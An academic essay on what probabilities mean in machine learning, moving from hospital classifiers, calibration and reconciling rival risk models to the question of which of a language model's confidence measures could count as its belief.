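Machine learning textbooks usually treat data as draws from a probability distribution. For the hospital, we can picture an urn full of slips, each with a patient's form on one side and the result of the operation on the other. Each new patient is a slip drawn from the urn and then put back. The draws are independent, because one result does not affect the next, and identically distributed, because the contents of the urn never change (together, "i.i.d.").

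If the urn exists, there is a strong case for the objective reading. Suppose that 66% of the slips with a certain form record a recovery. A sample of 100 such patients will usually contain between 57 and 75 recoveries, so the 70 in the hospital's records are unsurprising. A sample of 10,000 will usually come within one percentage point of 66%. Average log loss is lowest when the output equals the share in the urn, so a flexible program should approach 0.66 as it gets more records. If two programs output 0.66 and 0.71 for the same patient, they are estimating the same quantity, and at least one of them is wrong. An output can be right or wrong even for a form that nobody has handed in, provided that the urn contains slips with that form.

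Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, deny that there is such an urn when the data are about people, though they accept it as a useful idealisation for roulette wheels and random number generators. Suppose we want to predict whether somebody will commit a crime within a year. The obvious candidate for the urn is the real population, such as everyone in the United States over ten or twenty years. The true probability for a certain kind of person would then be the share of people of that kind who commit a crime within a year. That share can change a great deal depending on whether we count ten years or twenty, and no fact determines which to use.

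Höltgen and Williamson measured this effect on US census data. They trained pairs of models to predict income, one on 2017 data and the other on data from 2014 to 2017. The two models in a pair were about equally accurate on 2018 data, but for the best type of model, around 10% of the predictions differed by at least 10%.

Detailed forms make the problem worse. Suppose only three people among millions share a profile, with a very high income and everything else in their favour, and two of them happen to default on a loan. If the urn is the real population, the true probability of default for this profile is 2/3. A good program outputs a much lower number, because it also uses the records of people with similar profiles, and a sensible lender would prefer it to a program that matches the supposed truth. The three people also do not go back into the urn, since next year's applicants will be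 different people.

A defender could say that the three are a tiny sample from some deeper tendency. Höltgen and Williamson compare this move to that of the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet, who explained the steadiness of national crime rates by inventing an "average man". They show that we can describe such steadiness without inventing anything. Suppose we choose a training set from a finite set of people. If the training set is large and the family of models is limited, then for the vast majority of possible choices, the error rate on the people left out is close to the error rate on the people chosen. This result adapts a classic theorem by Vladimir Vapnik, replacing the true distribution with a count of possible choices.

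The theorem does not establish that the hospital's records are one of the typical choices. Nobody chose them at random, and they all come from the past, while the program will run on future patients. Anyone relying on the result has to judge that past and future patients are alike in the relevant ways, which is close to de Finetti's judgement of exchangeability. Learning theory can therefore do without a true distribution, but it still needs this assumption about patients. There is also still a frequency, the share of next year's patients who will recover, and 0.69 may turn out to be close to it.

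Kim asks when a machine could learn a true probability, if there is one, and proves that it can do so if and only if it can observe the probability directly, which roughly means calculating it as a frequency in the true population. To learn the probability in this sense, the machine may be wrong only finitely often out of infinitely many opportunities, and it must have an assurance of this. Kim illustrates the difficulty with a rule that Oakes proposed in 1985, under which the true probability depends on the forecast. If the forecast x is at most 0.5, the true probability is x + 0.5, and otherwise it is 1 − x. When the machine forecasts 0.3, the true probability is 0.8, and if it changes its forecast to 0.8, the true probability becomes 0.2. Kim concludes that machines can do without independent data, but that they need the distribution to stay the same or to have some similar stability.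 Höltgen and Williamson find that assumption the least believable in social settings.

In their later paper, Kim and Kang call the i.i.d. assumption circular, because no finite record could establish it and it takes for granted the structure the machine is supposed to learn. They describe one case in which a machine doesn't need the assumption. It can learn the probability of a sentence over a finite ideal corpus of text, because that probability can be determined from a record in a finite time. They also hold that a real machine can approximate a true probability only where an ideal machine could learn it exactly. This standard is much higher than a hospital needs, but if they are right, a hospital with a changing population can't explain why 0.69 is useful by calling it an approximation to the truth.

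### Calibration

Calibration supplies a frequency that the hospital can check. Let s(X) be the number that a system gives to case X, and let Y(X) be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The system is calibrated if, for every number r that it gives,

P(Y(X) = 1 | s(X) = r) = r.

If the classifier is calibrated, 69% of the patients who get 0.69 recover. Those patients may have nothing else in common, and nobody has to imagine repeating one person's operation to get this frequency. This fits Vervoort's view that scientists always verify a probability as a relative frequency.

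Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and recall the person who loses 1 unit by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by being caught without one, and who therefore carries it whenever the probability of rain is above 0.25. Here are three forecasters, all perfectly calibrated:

| Forecasts over 100 days | Average squared penalty | Units lost by following them |
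|---|---|---|
| 0.3 every day | 0.21 | 70 |
| 0.6 on 40 days (24 wet), 0.1 on 60 days (6 wet) | 0.15 | 34 |
| 1 on the 30 wet days, 0 on the others | 0 | 0 |

The forecaster who always gives 0.3 reports only the base rate, the overall share of wet days. Following this forecast is better than never carrying an umbrella, which costs 90, but the advice is the same every day and anyone with a rainfall table could have given it. The other two forecasters separate wet days from dry ones, which statisticians call sharpness or refinement. Höltgen therefore warns against making calibration the only test of a forecast. The squared penalty reflects both calibration and sharpness, and since all three forecasters are equally well calibrated, their penalties differ only because of sharpness.

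Even a sharp and calibrated forecast does not settle which group a person's number describes. Hu's *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises this problem in the debate about whether risk scores are fair. Some philosophers and computer scientists want scores to be calibrated within each group, such as each race or sex, so that a score "means the same thing" for everybody. Hu replies that everybody belongs to many groups.

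Suppose a system gives 100 patients a 0.7 probability of recovery, and 70 recover. These include 35 of the 50 women and 35 of the 50 men, so the score is perfectly calibrated for both sexes. But only 16 of the 40 smokers recover, compared with 54 of the 60 non-smokers. For a woman who smokes, 0.7 matches the recovery rate among women but is much higher than the 40% rate among smokers. Calibration by sex doesn't establish that sex is the group that matters for her, so the reference class problem arises again.

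Requiring calibration in every group doesn't solve the problem, because only a perfect predictor could meet that requirement. Hu points out that for any predictor that makes errors, we can collect the cases it got wrong into a group of their own. For example, the 30 patients who got 0.7 and did not recover form a group with a recovery rate of zero.

A fair reply is that nobody could have picked out those 30 patients before their operations. For the same reason, von Mises did not allow a selection rule to use a trial's own result. If we count only groups we can identify from the form, an imperfect program can be calibrated in all of them. But the smoker's problem remains, because a program in actual use will be calibrated for some identifiable groups and not others, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

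### Individual risk

*On Individual Risk* compares reasoning from groups to individuals with reasoning from individuals to groups. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) uses a court case to show the trouble with going from groups to individuals. Officers at John F. Kennedy airport arrested Charles Shonubi, a toll-booth operator from New Jersey, with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. He may have made eight smuggling trips, and the sentencing guidelines required an estimate of the total quantity. A government statistician based the estimate on Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport over the same period. He could have used smugglers caught anywhere, smugglers who lived in New Jersey, or toll-booth operators, and he would have got a different total from each group.

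We can also use frequencies to test a model on groups, by comparing the average number it gives the patients in a group with the share of them who recovered. If a model's numbers for smokers average 0.7 and 40% of them recover, it is wrong about some smokers, although we can't tell which ones. Each further group adds another test. Dawid concludes that there is essentially one correct risk for each person, because two sets of forecasts that pass the test for every group the available information can pick out must be almost identical. But this result holds only in the limit. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) point out in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that two forecasters who pass all these tests can still disagree substantially on any finite set of cases.

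Such disagreements can change how doctors treat people. Chang and colleagues report a comparison of three validated scores for heart disease risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

Roth and colleagues offer a procedure, called Reconcile, for two models that disagree about the same people. It needs a set of records that neither model saw in training, and in outline it works like this:

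1. Find the people for whom the two models' numbers differ by more than a chosen margin. Stop if they make up less than a chosen share of everyone.
2. Split them into those who get the higher number from model A and those who get it from model B.
3. In each part, compare each model's average number with the share of people for whom the event occurred. Multiply the square of the gap by the size of the part, and pick the model and the part with the largest result.
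4. Shift that model's number for everyone in that part by the size of the gap, and go back to the start.

Suppose there are 1,000 patients, no two with the same form. For 200 of them, model A's number is more than 0.05 above model B's. Model A's numbers for these 200 average 0.80 and model B's average 0.60, while 130 of the patients, or 65%, recovered. Model A is therefore 0.15 too high on average, and model B is 0.05 too low. If we lower model A's number by 0.15 for all 200, model A's average squared error over the 1,000 patients falls by 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0045.

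Whenever the two models' averages differ by more than the margin, the procedure finds something to correct, because the averages can't both equal the recorded frequency. Every correction lowers a squared error that can't go below zero, so the process must end, leaving two models that nearly agree about nearly everyone. Both are at least as accurate on those records as they were at the start.

The guarantee can require a lot of data. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 1/(α³ε²) records suffice, where α is the share of people on whom the models may still disagree and ε is the margin. If both are 0.05, that is 3.2 million records, compared with 8,000 for estimating a single frequency in a group that makes up 5% of the population. Roth and colleagues still call the requirement remarkably small, because it doesn't grow with the complexity of the models or the length of the form. Fewer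 records may be enough in practice.

Roth and colleagues stress that Reconcile guarantees agreement, not truth. Suppose the probability of rain is 1/2 every day. The records of rain would look the same if, before time began, God had picked half the days at random and made rain certain on those and impossible on the rest. Two models that give 1/2 every day already agree, so Reconcile leaves them unchanged, even if somebody could build a better one. The guarantee also allows exceptions. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom the models still disagree, who gets no comfort from the agreement about the other 99%. They suggest spending more time and expertise on such cases, or using whichever number favours Kasey.

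Chang and colleagues present Reconcile as a solution to the reference class problem. Höltgen and Williamson object that it assumes people are drawn with replacement from one fixed distribution, so it can't promise better predictions about people with unique profiles who were not in the data. They add that it takes as given the choice of what to record about people. Roth and colleagues answer this second objection well by pointing out that we can add any missing detail, down to the position of every molecule in a person's body, without weakening the guarantee. They have no similar answer for a population that changes.

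Reconcile weakens one premise of the argument for the belief reading, namely that the output changes with the design and random start of training while the patient stays the same. If the hospital's two programs differ widely about many patients, the hospital can use its own records to show that at least one of them is wrong and to improve it. We treat rival estimates this way, but not differences of taste. However, the records correct averages over groups, and the number for any one patient still depends on the models that the hospital happened to start with.

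### Probabilities as the outputs of prediction methods

Höltgen gives up the search for true probabilities but keeps the comparison with frequencies. The account has three definitions:

- A predictor is a function p: 𝒳 × 𝒜 → ℝ, where 𝒳 is a set of possible descriptions and 𝒜 is an algebra, meaning a collection of events that also contains their negations and combinations.
- A prediction method for an event A in 𝒜 is a scheme, whether or not anybody has spelled it out, for selecting a predictor p and for constructing an abstraction x in 𝒳 of the situation.
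- Predictions p₁, …, p_d are calibrated for the observations y₁, …, y_d, each of which is 0 or 1, if p₁ + … + p_d = y₁ + … + y_d.

A probability is then the number p(x, A). In the hospital, x is the completed form, A is recovery, and p is the trained classifier. The form leaves out almost everything about the patient. The same description fits games of chance. A gambler with an 8-sided die and a 20-sided die ignores the croupier's name and the surface of the table, uses only the symmetry of the dice, and assigns probability 1/8 to each face of the first and 1/20 to each face of the second. These numbers look objective because further information rarely changes them. But in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than symmetry does, and they used it successfully in casinos.

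This calibration condition is broader than the formula in the previous part because it covers any finite set of predictions, equal or not. When every prediction equals p, the condition requires p to be the share of the events that occurred, which is what Venn meant by a probability. Finite frequentism is therefore a special case of this test for predictions.

The test can be far too easy on a single set. If one of two days is wet, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 1 on the dry day and 0 on the wet one passes, because the forecasts and the outcomes both sum to 1. To show that calibration leads to good decisions, Höltgen therefore requires it on every set of events with the same utility. The umbrella carrier's losses depend on whether the forecast was above or below 0.25, so the two days belong to different sets and the forecaster fails on both.

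The definition of a predictor doesn't require it to obey Kolmogorov's axioms, but Höltgen derives them from calibration. Negative predictions can't add up to a count of events. Suppose a calibrated set includes one prediction that a die will show one and another that it will show two. If we replace them with a single prediction that it will show one or two, the total stays correct only if the new prediction equals the sum of the two it replaced.

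A record of calibration is also evidence about cases outside the record. If a method's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average across a population, at most about one in ten of the possible samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 0.05, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. A good record is therefore unlikely to be an accident, provided that its cases resemble the rest. The finite version of learning theory needed the same condition.

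Höltgen claims to have kept what is right in both the frequency and the belief views, and calls the result "a variant of Bayesianism without degrees of belief or betting". The account explains why people want their numbers to match frequencies, and why there can be several good numbers for one patient. But a frequentist has to accept that a probability is not a fact about the world, and a subjectivist has to accept that it need not be anyone's belief. The account is also weakest for single cases, which the belief view handles best. A patient choosing a treatment for breast cancer makes one serious decision, and Höltgen concedes that we can't expect calibration on so small a set. Good calibration in the past still gives the patient a small reason to rely on the number.

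### What the 72% counted

On the morning of the US presidential election of 8 November 2016, the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning. The New York Times gave her 91%, the Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%. Donald Trump won. Crane and Martin (2017), in *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, ask what these probabilities meant.

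FiveThirtyEight simulated the election many times with a mathematical model, and Clinton won 72% of the runs. Crane and Martin call this a "synthetic frequency". It is a real count of simulation runs. More runs would bring it closer to the probability the model implies, but would add no information about the voters. It also depends on the model's assumptions. Two weeks earlier, Silver had put Clinton's chance at 85% and acknowledged that other assumptions would give figures from 90% to 99.8%.

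Another frequency is how often events happen when FiveThirtyEight's methods give them a 72% chance. The methods are calibrated at that level if 72% of those events happen, which a long record of forecasts can test. Even then, 28% of those events don't happen, so one Trump victory doesn't refute the methods. It counts more heavily against the 99% forecast, because a calibrated forecaster is wrong at that level only once in a hundred times. Neither frequency is the share of 2016 elections that Clinton wins, since there was only one.

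The hospital's classifier also has both kinds of frequency. We could draw a thousand results at random from its distribution for one form and get about 690 recoveries without learning anything about patients. To find out how many patients who get 0.69 recover, we have to check their outcomes.

Crane and Martin prefer not to interpret a number like 72% at all. They propose ruling out only candidates whose probability falls below a small threshold, such as 5%. Under that rule, FiveThirtyEight and the New York Times should have announced that either candidate could win, while the other two forecasters would still have wrongly ruled out Trump.

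### Where frequency and belief conflict

The 72% could be a frequency among runs, a calibrated forecast and Silver's own credence all at once. He could run the simulation, adopt the result as his degree of belief, and find over the years that his 72% forecasts come true 72% of the time. Beliefs can pass or fail a test of calibration, like Ramsey's test for opinions about toadstools. According to a 1982 theorem of Dawid's, a coherent forecaster may even be certain of passing, but Kim points out that this certainty does not guarantee calibration.

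An output that estimates a true probability can also be a belief. Kim treats the machine's output as its subjective probability throughout, and counts the machine as having learned only if that output equals the objective probability. The output is then a belief in the modelling sense, and it is correct if it matches the objective probability for the urn.

The two views disagree about whether there is a true probability for the output to match. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) treats the probability that the next shot will be a goal as a summary of our belief, built from the shots we have counted and the prior we started with. It rejects the question of whether this number converges on an objective probability, because the question puts our beliefs on one side and an uninterpreted reality on the other. Anyone who thinks the data are drawn from a true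 distribution, like balls from an urn, has to ask that question. But Höltgen and Williamson also reject the true distribution, and they do not conclude that a model's outputs are beliefs. Showing that there is no such distribution is therefore not enough to establish that they are.

They also differ over what counts as a mistake. Suppose one program uses only sex and gives the woman who smokes 0.7, while another uses only smoking and gives her 0.4. Both are perfectly calibrated on the 100 patients. If there is a true probability for women who smoke, at most one program gives it, but if the numbers are only calibrated forecasts, both are right about the groups they describe. A strict follower of de Finetti would say both numbers are coherent and neither is an error, although a doctor who knows that she smokes has good reason not to rely on the 0.7.

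## Which of a language model's numbers would be its belief

The hospital's classifier gives one number for each form, so it is clear which number to interpret. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a learning system that continues text. If we want to know how confident it is that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*, we can get at least four numbers from it, and they often differ.

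### Four candidates

A language model's basic output is its next-token distribution. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given any text, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, as the classifier does. After "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", it might give the token "Yes" a probability of 0.6.

To write an answer, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The answer can therefore change from one run to the next, and we can count how often each answer appears. If we ask "Who directed Fight Club?" 100 times and get Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, the frequency of Fincher is 0.4.

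We can also simply ask how confident the model is. If it writes "75%", that is its stated probability.

The remaining candidate comes from inside the network. While a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from these activations. The probe in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts whether an answer is correct, using the formula

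p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the activations were 1.5 and −0.5, the weights 1 and 2, and b 0.3, the total would be 1.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the probe would output 0.69. In a real model, h contains thousands of numbers. The researchers choose what the probe learns to predict, so its output depends on their choice as well as on the model.

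### What researchers mean by a model's credence

Researchers often write that a language model is 75% confident of something. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers mean such statements literally, that it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences, and that even if they do, the usual ways of measuring those credences may be inaccurate.

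Keeling and Street argue that when researchers say "the model is 75% confident", they mean belief in the mental-state sense, the same kind of state that people have. Keeling and Street rule out two other readings. The first is that the phrase is shorthand for a token probability, but researchers attribute confidence about films and logical arguments, not only about which token comes next. The second is that it is shorthand for a useful number that engineers have got out of the model, whether or not it reflects any confidence. That would be enough for someone who only wanted calibrated numbers, but many researchers say they want honest models, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. They could not draw this distinction unless they thought a model might have confidence of its own.

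Researchers who literally attribute credences to language models may be wrong. In assessing whether models have credences, Keeling and Street set aside what models write about themselves, because a system trained to mimic human text might write the same things without having credences. They think the most promising argument for credences is that having them would explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated space using text commands and then describe the layout. Internal degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language.

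Probes provide some support, because they can use a model's activations to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence is true. But Keeling and Street point out that a probe would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. Even if the activations do encode beliefs, those beliefs might be all-or-nothing. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, add that something can carry information without believing it, as snow does when it holds the tracks of local wildlife.

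Hofweber and colleagues distinguish beliefs from other states by what makes them correct. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective if they predict text badly, so such a model has no beliefs. A model that has also learned from human ratings that reward truthful answers might have them. On this account, belief depends on a model's history. Two models with identical parameters would give identical answers, but one might have beliefs and the other none because their developers trained them for different purposes.

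Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose several conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists them as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The snow obviously fails the condition of use, since the tracks make no difference to anything it does.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a model uses its confidence when deciding whether to answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, multiple-choice questions with an option not to answer. They recorded its activations on 25 questions where it was much more confident in its best answer than in abstaining, and on 25 where the gap was small. They subtracted one average from the other, then added or subtracted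 a multiple of the difference from the model's activations while it processed 500 new questions. Without this change, the model declined to answer 28% of them. The strongest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7%.

This is better evidence than a probe's success, because changing the internal state changed the behaviour. It is less clear that the state is a degree of belief. The researchers selected it partly by how little probability the model gave to abstaining, so they may have found a general readiness to answer. A person's readiness to answer can differ from their confidence, for example when they guess or when they keep quiet about something they are sure of.

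### From tokens to a proposition

Keeling and Street's third claim is that, even if models have credences, our methods may miss them. An obvious problem with using next-token probabilities is that they apply to tokens, whereas credences apply to propositions. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a token probability of 0.7 as an estimated frequency of that token and "not a degree of belief in a proposition". A model could be perfectly calibrated about the next token and still give a high probability to a false statement that people often write.

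We therefore need a rule for getting from tokens to a proposition. Suppose a model gives these probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?":

| Yes | yes | No | no | unsure | all other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Keeling and Street consider three rules and reject them all.

| Rule | Calculation | Credence that Fincher directed it |
|---|---|---|
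| Simple: take the probability of "Yes" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Additive: add up all the tokens that mean yes | 0.6 + 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Normalised: divide the total for yes by the total for yes and no | 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.15) | 0.82 |

The simple rule leaves out "yes", which means the same as "Yes". The additive rule corrects this, but it counts probability assigned to irrelevant tokens, such as "triangle", against the proposition. Under this rule, the credences that Fincher did and did not direct the film are 0.7 and 0.15, which add up to only 0.85. The normalised rule leaves out the irrelevant tokens, but it also leaves out "unsure", which is a sensible answer.

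The last objection is more serious than it seems from the figure of 0.82. Another model might give 0.07 to tokens meaning yes, 0.015 to tokens meaning no, and 0.9 to "unsure". Its credence under the normalised rule would be 0.07/0.085, which is also about 0.82.

Hofweber and colleagues had defended essentially the normalised rule a month earlier, and they deliberately leave out expressions of certainty. If a model writes "I am certain that Fincher directed it", we want to know whether its credence is high enough to justify the remark. We could not check this if the remark had helped to determine the credence. They suggest splitting such a sentence into an answer, which counts towards the credence, and a comment on the model's own state, which does not. This argument is a good reason to ignore "I am certain". It is harder to apply to "unsure", which contains no answer, and ignoring "unsure"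 in the second model leaves a credence that depends on less than a tenth of the distribution.

We could instead count "unsure" as half a yes. The first model's credence would then be (0.7 + 0.05)/0.95, or 0.79, and the second model's would be 0.53. These figures are more reasonable, but we chose the one half ourselves, and we would also have to choose values for "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely". Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.7 for "Yes" with one of 0.12 for "probably", since "probably" already expresses a degree of confidence.

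A model may also give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and none of the rules determines which question to use. Adding up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning sometimes helps. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a model that recommends what to do about a patient. With one prompt it gives "urgent review" 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, and with a reworded prompt it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for urgent action is 0.60 both times.

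Dixon tested this kind of grouping on two models, using text about the economy and simulated cases with known exact probabilities. The grouped results were largely stable when he rephrased the evidence, but they depended on the order in which he presented it. He also uses cases with known answers to convert grouped probabilities into probabilities of the actual states. In his illustration, 0.60 for urgent phrases becomes 0.51 for an urgent condition. The 0.51 may be an excellent estimate, but it comes partly from the correction that the researcher fitted, and Dixon explicitly claims no access to the model's "true belief".

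### Temperature and sampling

The share of samples that give an answer seems to avoid these rules, since we only have to count. But the count depends on settings that the user chooses. The most important is the temperature, T, which enters the formula that turns a token's score xₖ into its probability:

pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ e^(xᵢ/T).

Suppose only two tokens matter, with a score of 2 for "Yes" and 0 for "No".

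| Temperature | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and a high one flattens them. In 1,000 runs we would expect about 730, 880 or 980 answers of "Yes", depending on the temperature, although the model and its scores stay the same. Another common setting, top-p, draws only from the most probable tokens, adding them until their total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 and a temperature of 1, "Yes" reaches the threshold alone, so every answer is "Yes".

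Keeling and Street assume that a model's parameters fix its credences, if it has any. A number that users can change at will is then a poor measure of those credences. They suggest that the temperature developers used in training, usually 1, may be privileged. Training adjusted the parameters until the probabilities at that temperature had a low log loss, so other temperatures distort what the model learned. For the same reason, Keeling and Street would sample from the whole distribution. They add that these choices only remove distortions, and that we would still need a reason to think that a model's credences show up in the frequencies of its answers.

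Calibration can favour a temperature far from 1. Kumaran and colleagues found that the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, were best calibrated on 1,000 quiz questions at a temperature of 4.1. At that temperature, scores of 2 and 0 give "Yes" a probability of only 0.62. The rescaled numbers were also better predictors of when the model would decline to answer, accounting for about 15% of the variation, compared with 6% for the original ones. This gives anyone who thinks a credence is whatever explains behaviour some reason to prefer 4.1 to 1, though someone who wants to know what the model learned about text can still prefer 1.

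### Completions, responses and events

In *Express Your Doubts* (2026, first posted in 2025), Wagner and Abend explain why a model's token probabilities may not represent its beliefs, even at the right temperature. They distinguish three easily confused tasks: predicting how a text continues, choosing the best response to a question, and estimating how likely an event is. The ideal probabilities differ between these tasks.

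When a good language model continues the sentence "The coin landed on", its probabilities match what people write. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time but people mention heads more often than that, the right probability for "heads" might be 0.9. Models do tend to favour "heads", even when the prompt describes the coin as fair. They have also described bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow.

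If the task is to predict the next toss, and the model scores a point for being right, the best policy is to give the more likely outcome a probability of 1, as with the linear score. Always answering "heads" is right 60% of the time, while answering "heads" in 60% of cases and "tails" in 40% is right only 52% of the time. The right answer is 0.6 only when the task is to estimate the probability of heads, and the model then has to write that number out.

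| Task | Ideal output for the 60/40 coin |
|---|---|
| Continue the text | "heads" as often as people write it, perhaps 0.9 |
| Predict the toss | "heads" every time |
| Estimate the probability | the number 0.6 |

Developers first train a model to continue text, and then usually train it further to give responses that people rate highly. People rate single responses rather than whole distributions, so this later training pushes probability towards the best answer. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its original distribution, which keeps some probability on other answers. A finished chatbot's probabilities can therefore lie between the completion and response ideals, and neither ideal is an estimate of an event's probability.

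If Wagner and Abend are right, a model that gives "heads" a token probability of 1 need not be overconfident. They think researchers who report poor calibration after comparing such probabilities with the share of correct answers have often compared two things that were never supposed to match. The argument also applies to repeated samples. If a model had credences of 0.4 in Fincher, 0.35 in Coppola and 0.25 in Tarantino, and aimed only to be correct, it would name Fincher every time. This is a specific reason to doubt, as Keeling and Street do, that the frequencies of a model's answers reveal its credences.

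Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model for the probability, because an agent that tries to be accurate has no reason to write anything but its estimate. They admit that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated, but attribute this to what models know and how they reason, which further training can improve.

Keeling and Street are more doubtful about stated probabilities, since the model produces them by drawing tokens at random, as it does all its text. It may write 75% now and 60% a minute later. They allow that a cluster of replies could be informative. If nearly all of 100 replies lie between 93% and 97%, it is plausible to infer a credence of about 95%, provided that something links the replies to the credence. Wagner and Abend explain why a stated number is the right form for an estimate of an event, but a model could write such numbers without having any estimate, so their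 argument doesn't supply that link.

### Do the numbers agree?

If a model's stated probabilities, its token probabilities and the agreement among its sampled answers all measured one inner quantity, we would expect them to agree roughly. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be correct. Later comparisons of these measures reached conflicting results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated probabilities were better calibrated than probabilities based on sampling, one in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and one in which agreement among samples beat stated probabilities. It also shows that which measure does best can depend on how they are compared, even for the same answers.

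Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three of the candidates on small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They had all three numbers for 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. They measured each number's average squared error after adjusting it to improve its calibration.

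| Source of the forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always forecasting 0.28 | 0.202 |
| Stated confidence | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.147 |

All three numbers were somewhat informative, and stated confidence was the least so. Before the adjustment, the correlation between stated confidence and the probe was only 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The probe and the samples agreed better, partly because Ghosh and colleagues had trained the probe to predict whether the samples would disagree.

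Stated confidence also depended on the format of the request. Confidence given as a number from 0 to 100 had a correlation of 0.13 with confidence given as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". In another format, the model could answer a question or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. With a credence of p, answering is worth p − 2(1 − p) points on average, so it is better than passing whenever p is above 2/3. The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but passed on 27% of those questions. Either the stated numbers were not the models' credences, or the models did not act on those credences.

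Kumaran and colleagues found a closer but still modest correlation, 0.3 to 0.4, between token-based confidence and stated confidence in larger models, including GPT-4o. Each measure helped predict whether the model would decline to answer, even after controlling for the other. In Gemma, probes of activations from just before the model answered accounted for 58% of the variation in token-based confidence and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. The researchers infer that both measures incompletely reflect a richer internal state. Kumaran (2026) later reported in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence predicted whether four models would stand by an answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

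The most accurate of a model's numbers need not be its belief. The cee-lo optimist's record of two wins in 400 rounds gives far better forecasts than a credence of 0.999, but 0.999 is still what the optimist believes. We can use squared errors to decide which number to rely on when we want to answer a question. To find out which number is the model's belief, we have to look at what the model does, and an inaccurate number may still predict its behavior well.

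### Inferring a belief from decisions

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a number from a model's behaviour, much as Ramsey inferred credences from preferences. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy), and social science experiments with results to predict. For each case they gave a model 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

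They then assumed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16 replies to a case, and that a higher number made every "yes" more likely. They estimated the number from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of replies in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

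The stated probability was a good measure of the hidden number in the best models. On its own it gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive power that all the other replies gave together. It was significantly worse in weak models, which may partly explain why Ghosh and colleagues found so little in the stated confidence of small ones. The strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined in detail, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, is far more capable than any Qwen2.5 model.

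This result supports Keeling and Street's claim that credences exist, because one internal degree of confidence would explain why 16 different prompts get matching replies, but it does not prove the claim. Keeling and Street distinguish credences as real mental states, which cause behaviour, from credences as a convenient summary of behaviour, and they think researchers mean the first. Smolin and Wilder's method finds credences in the second sense, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

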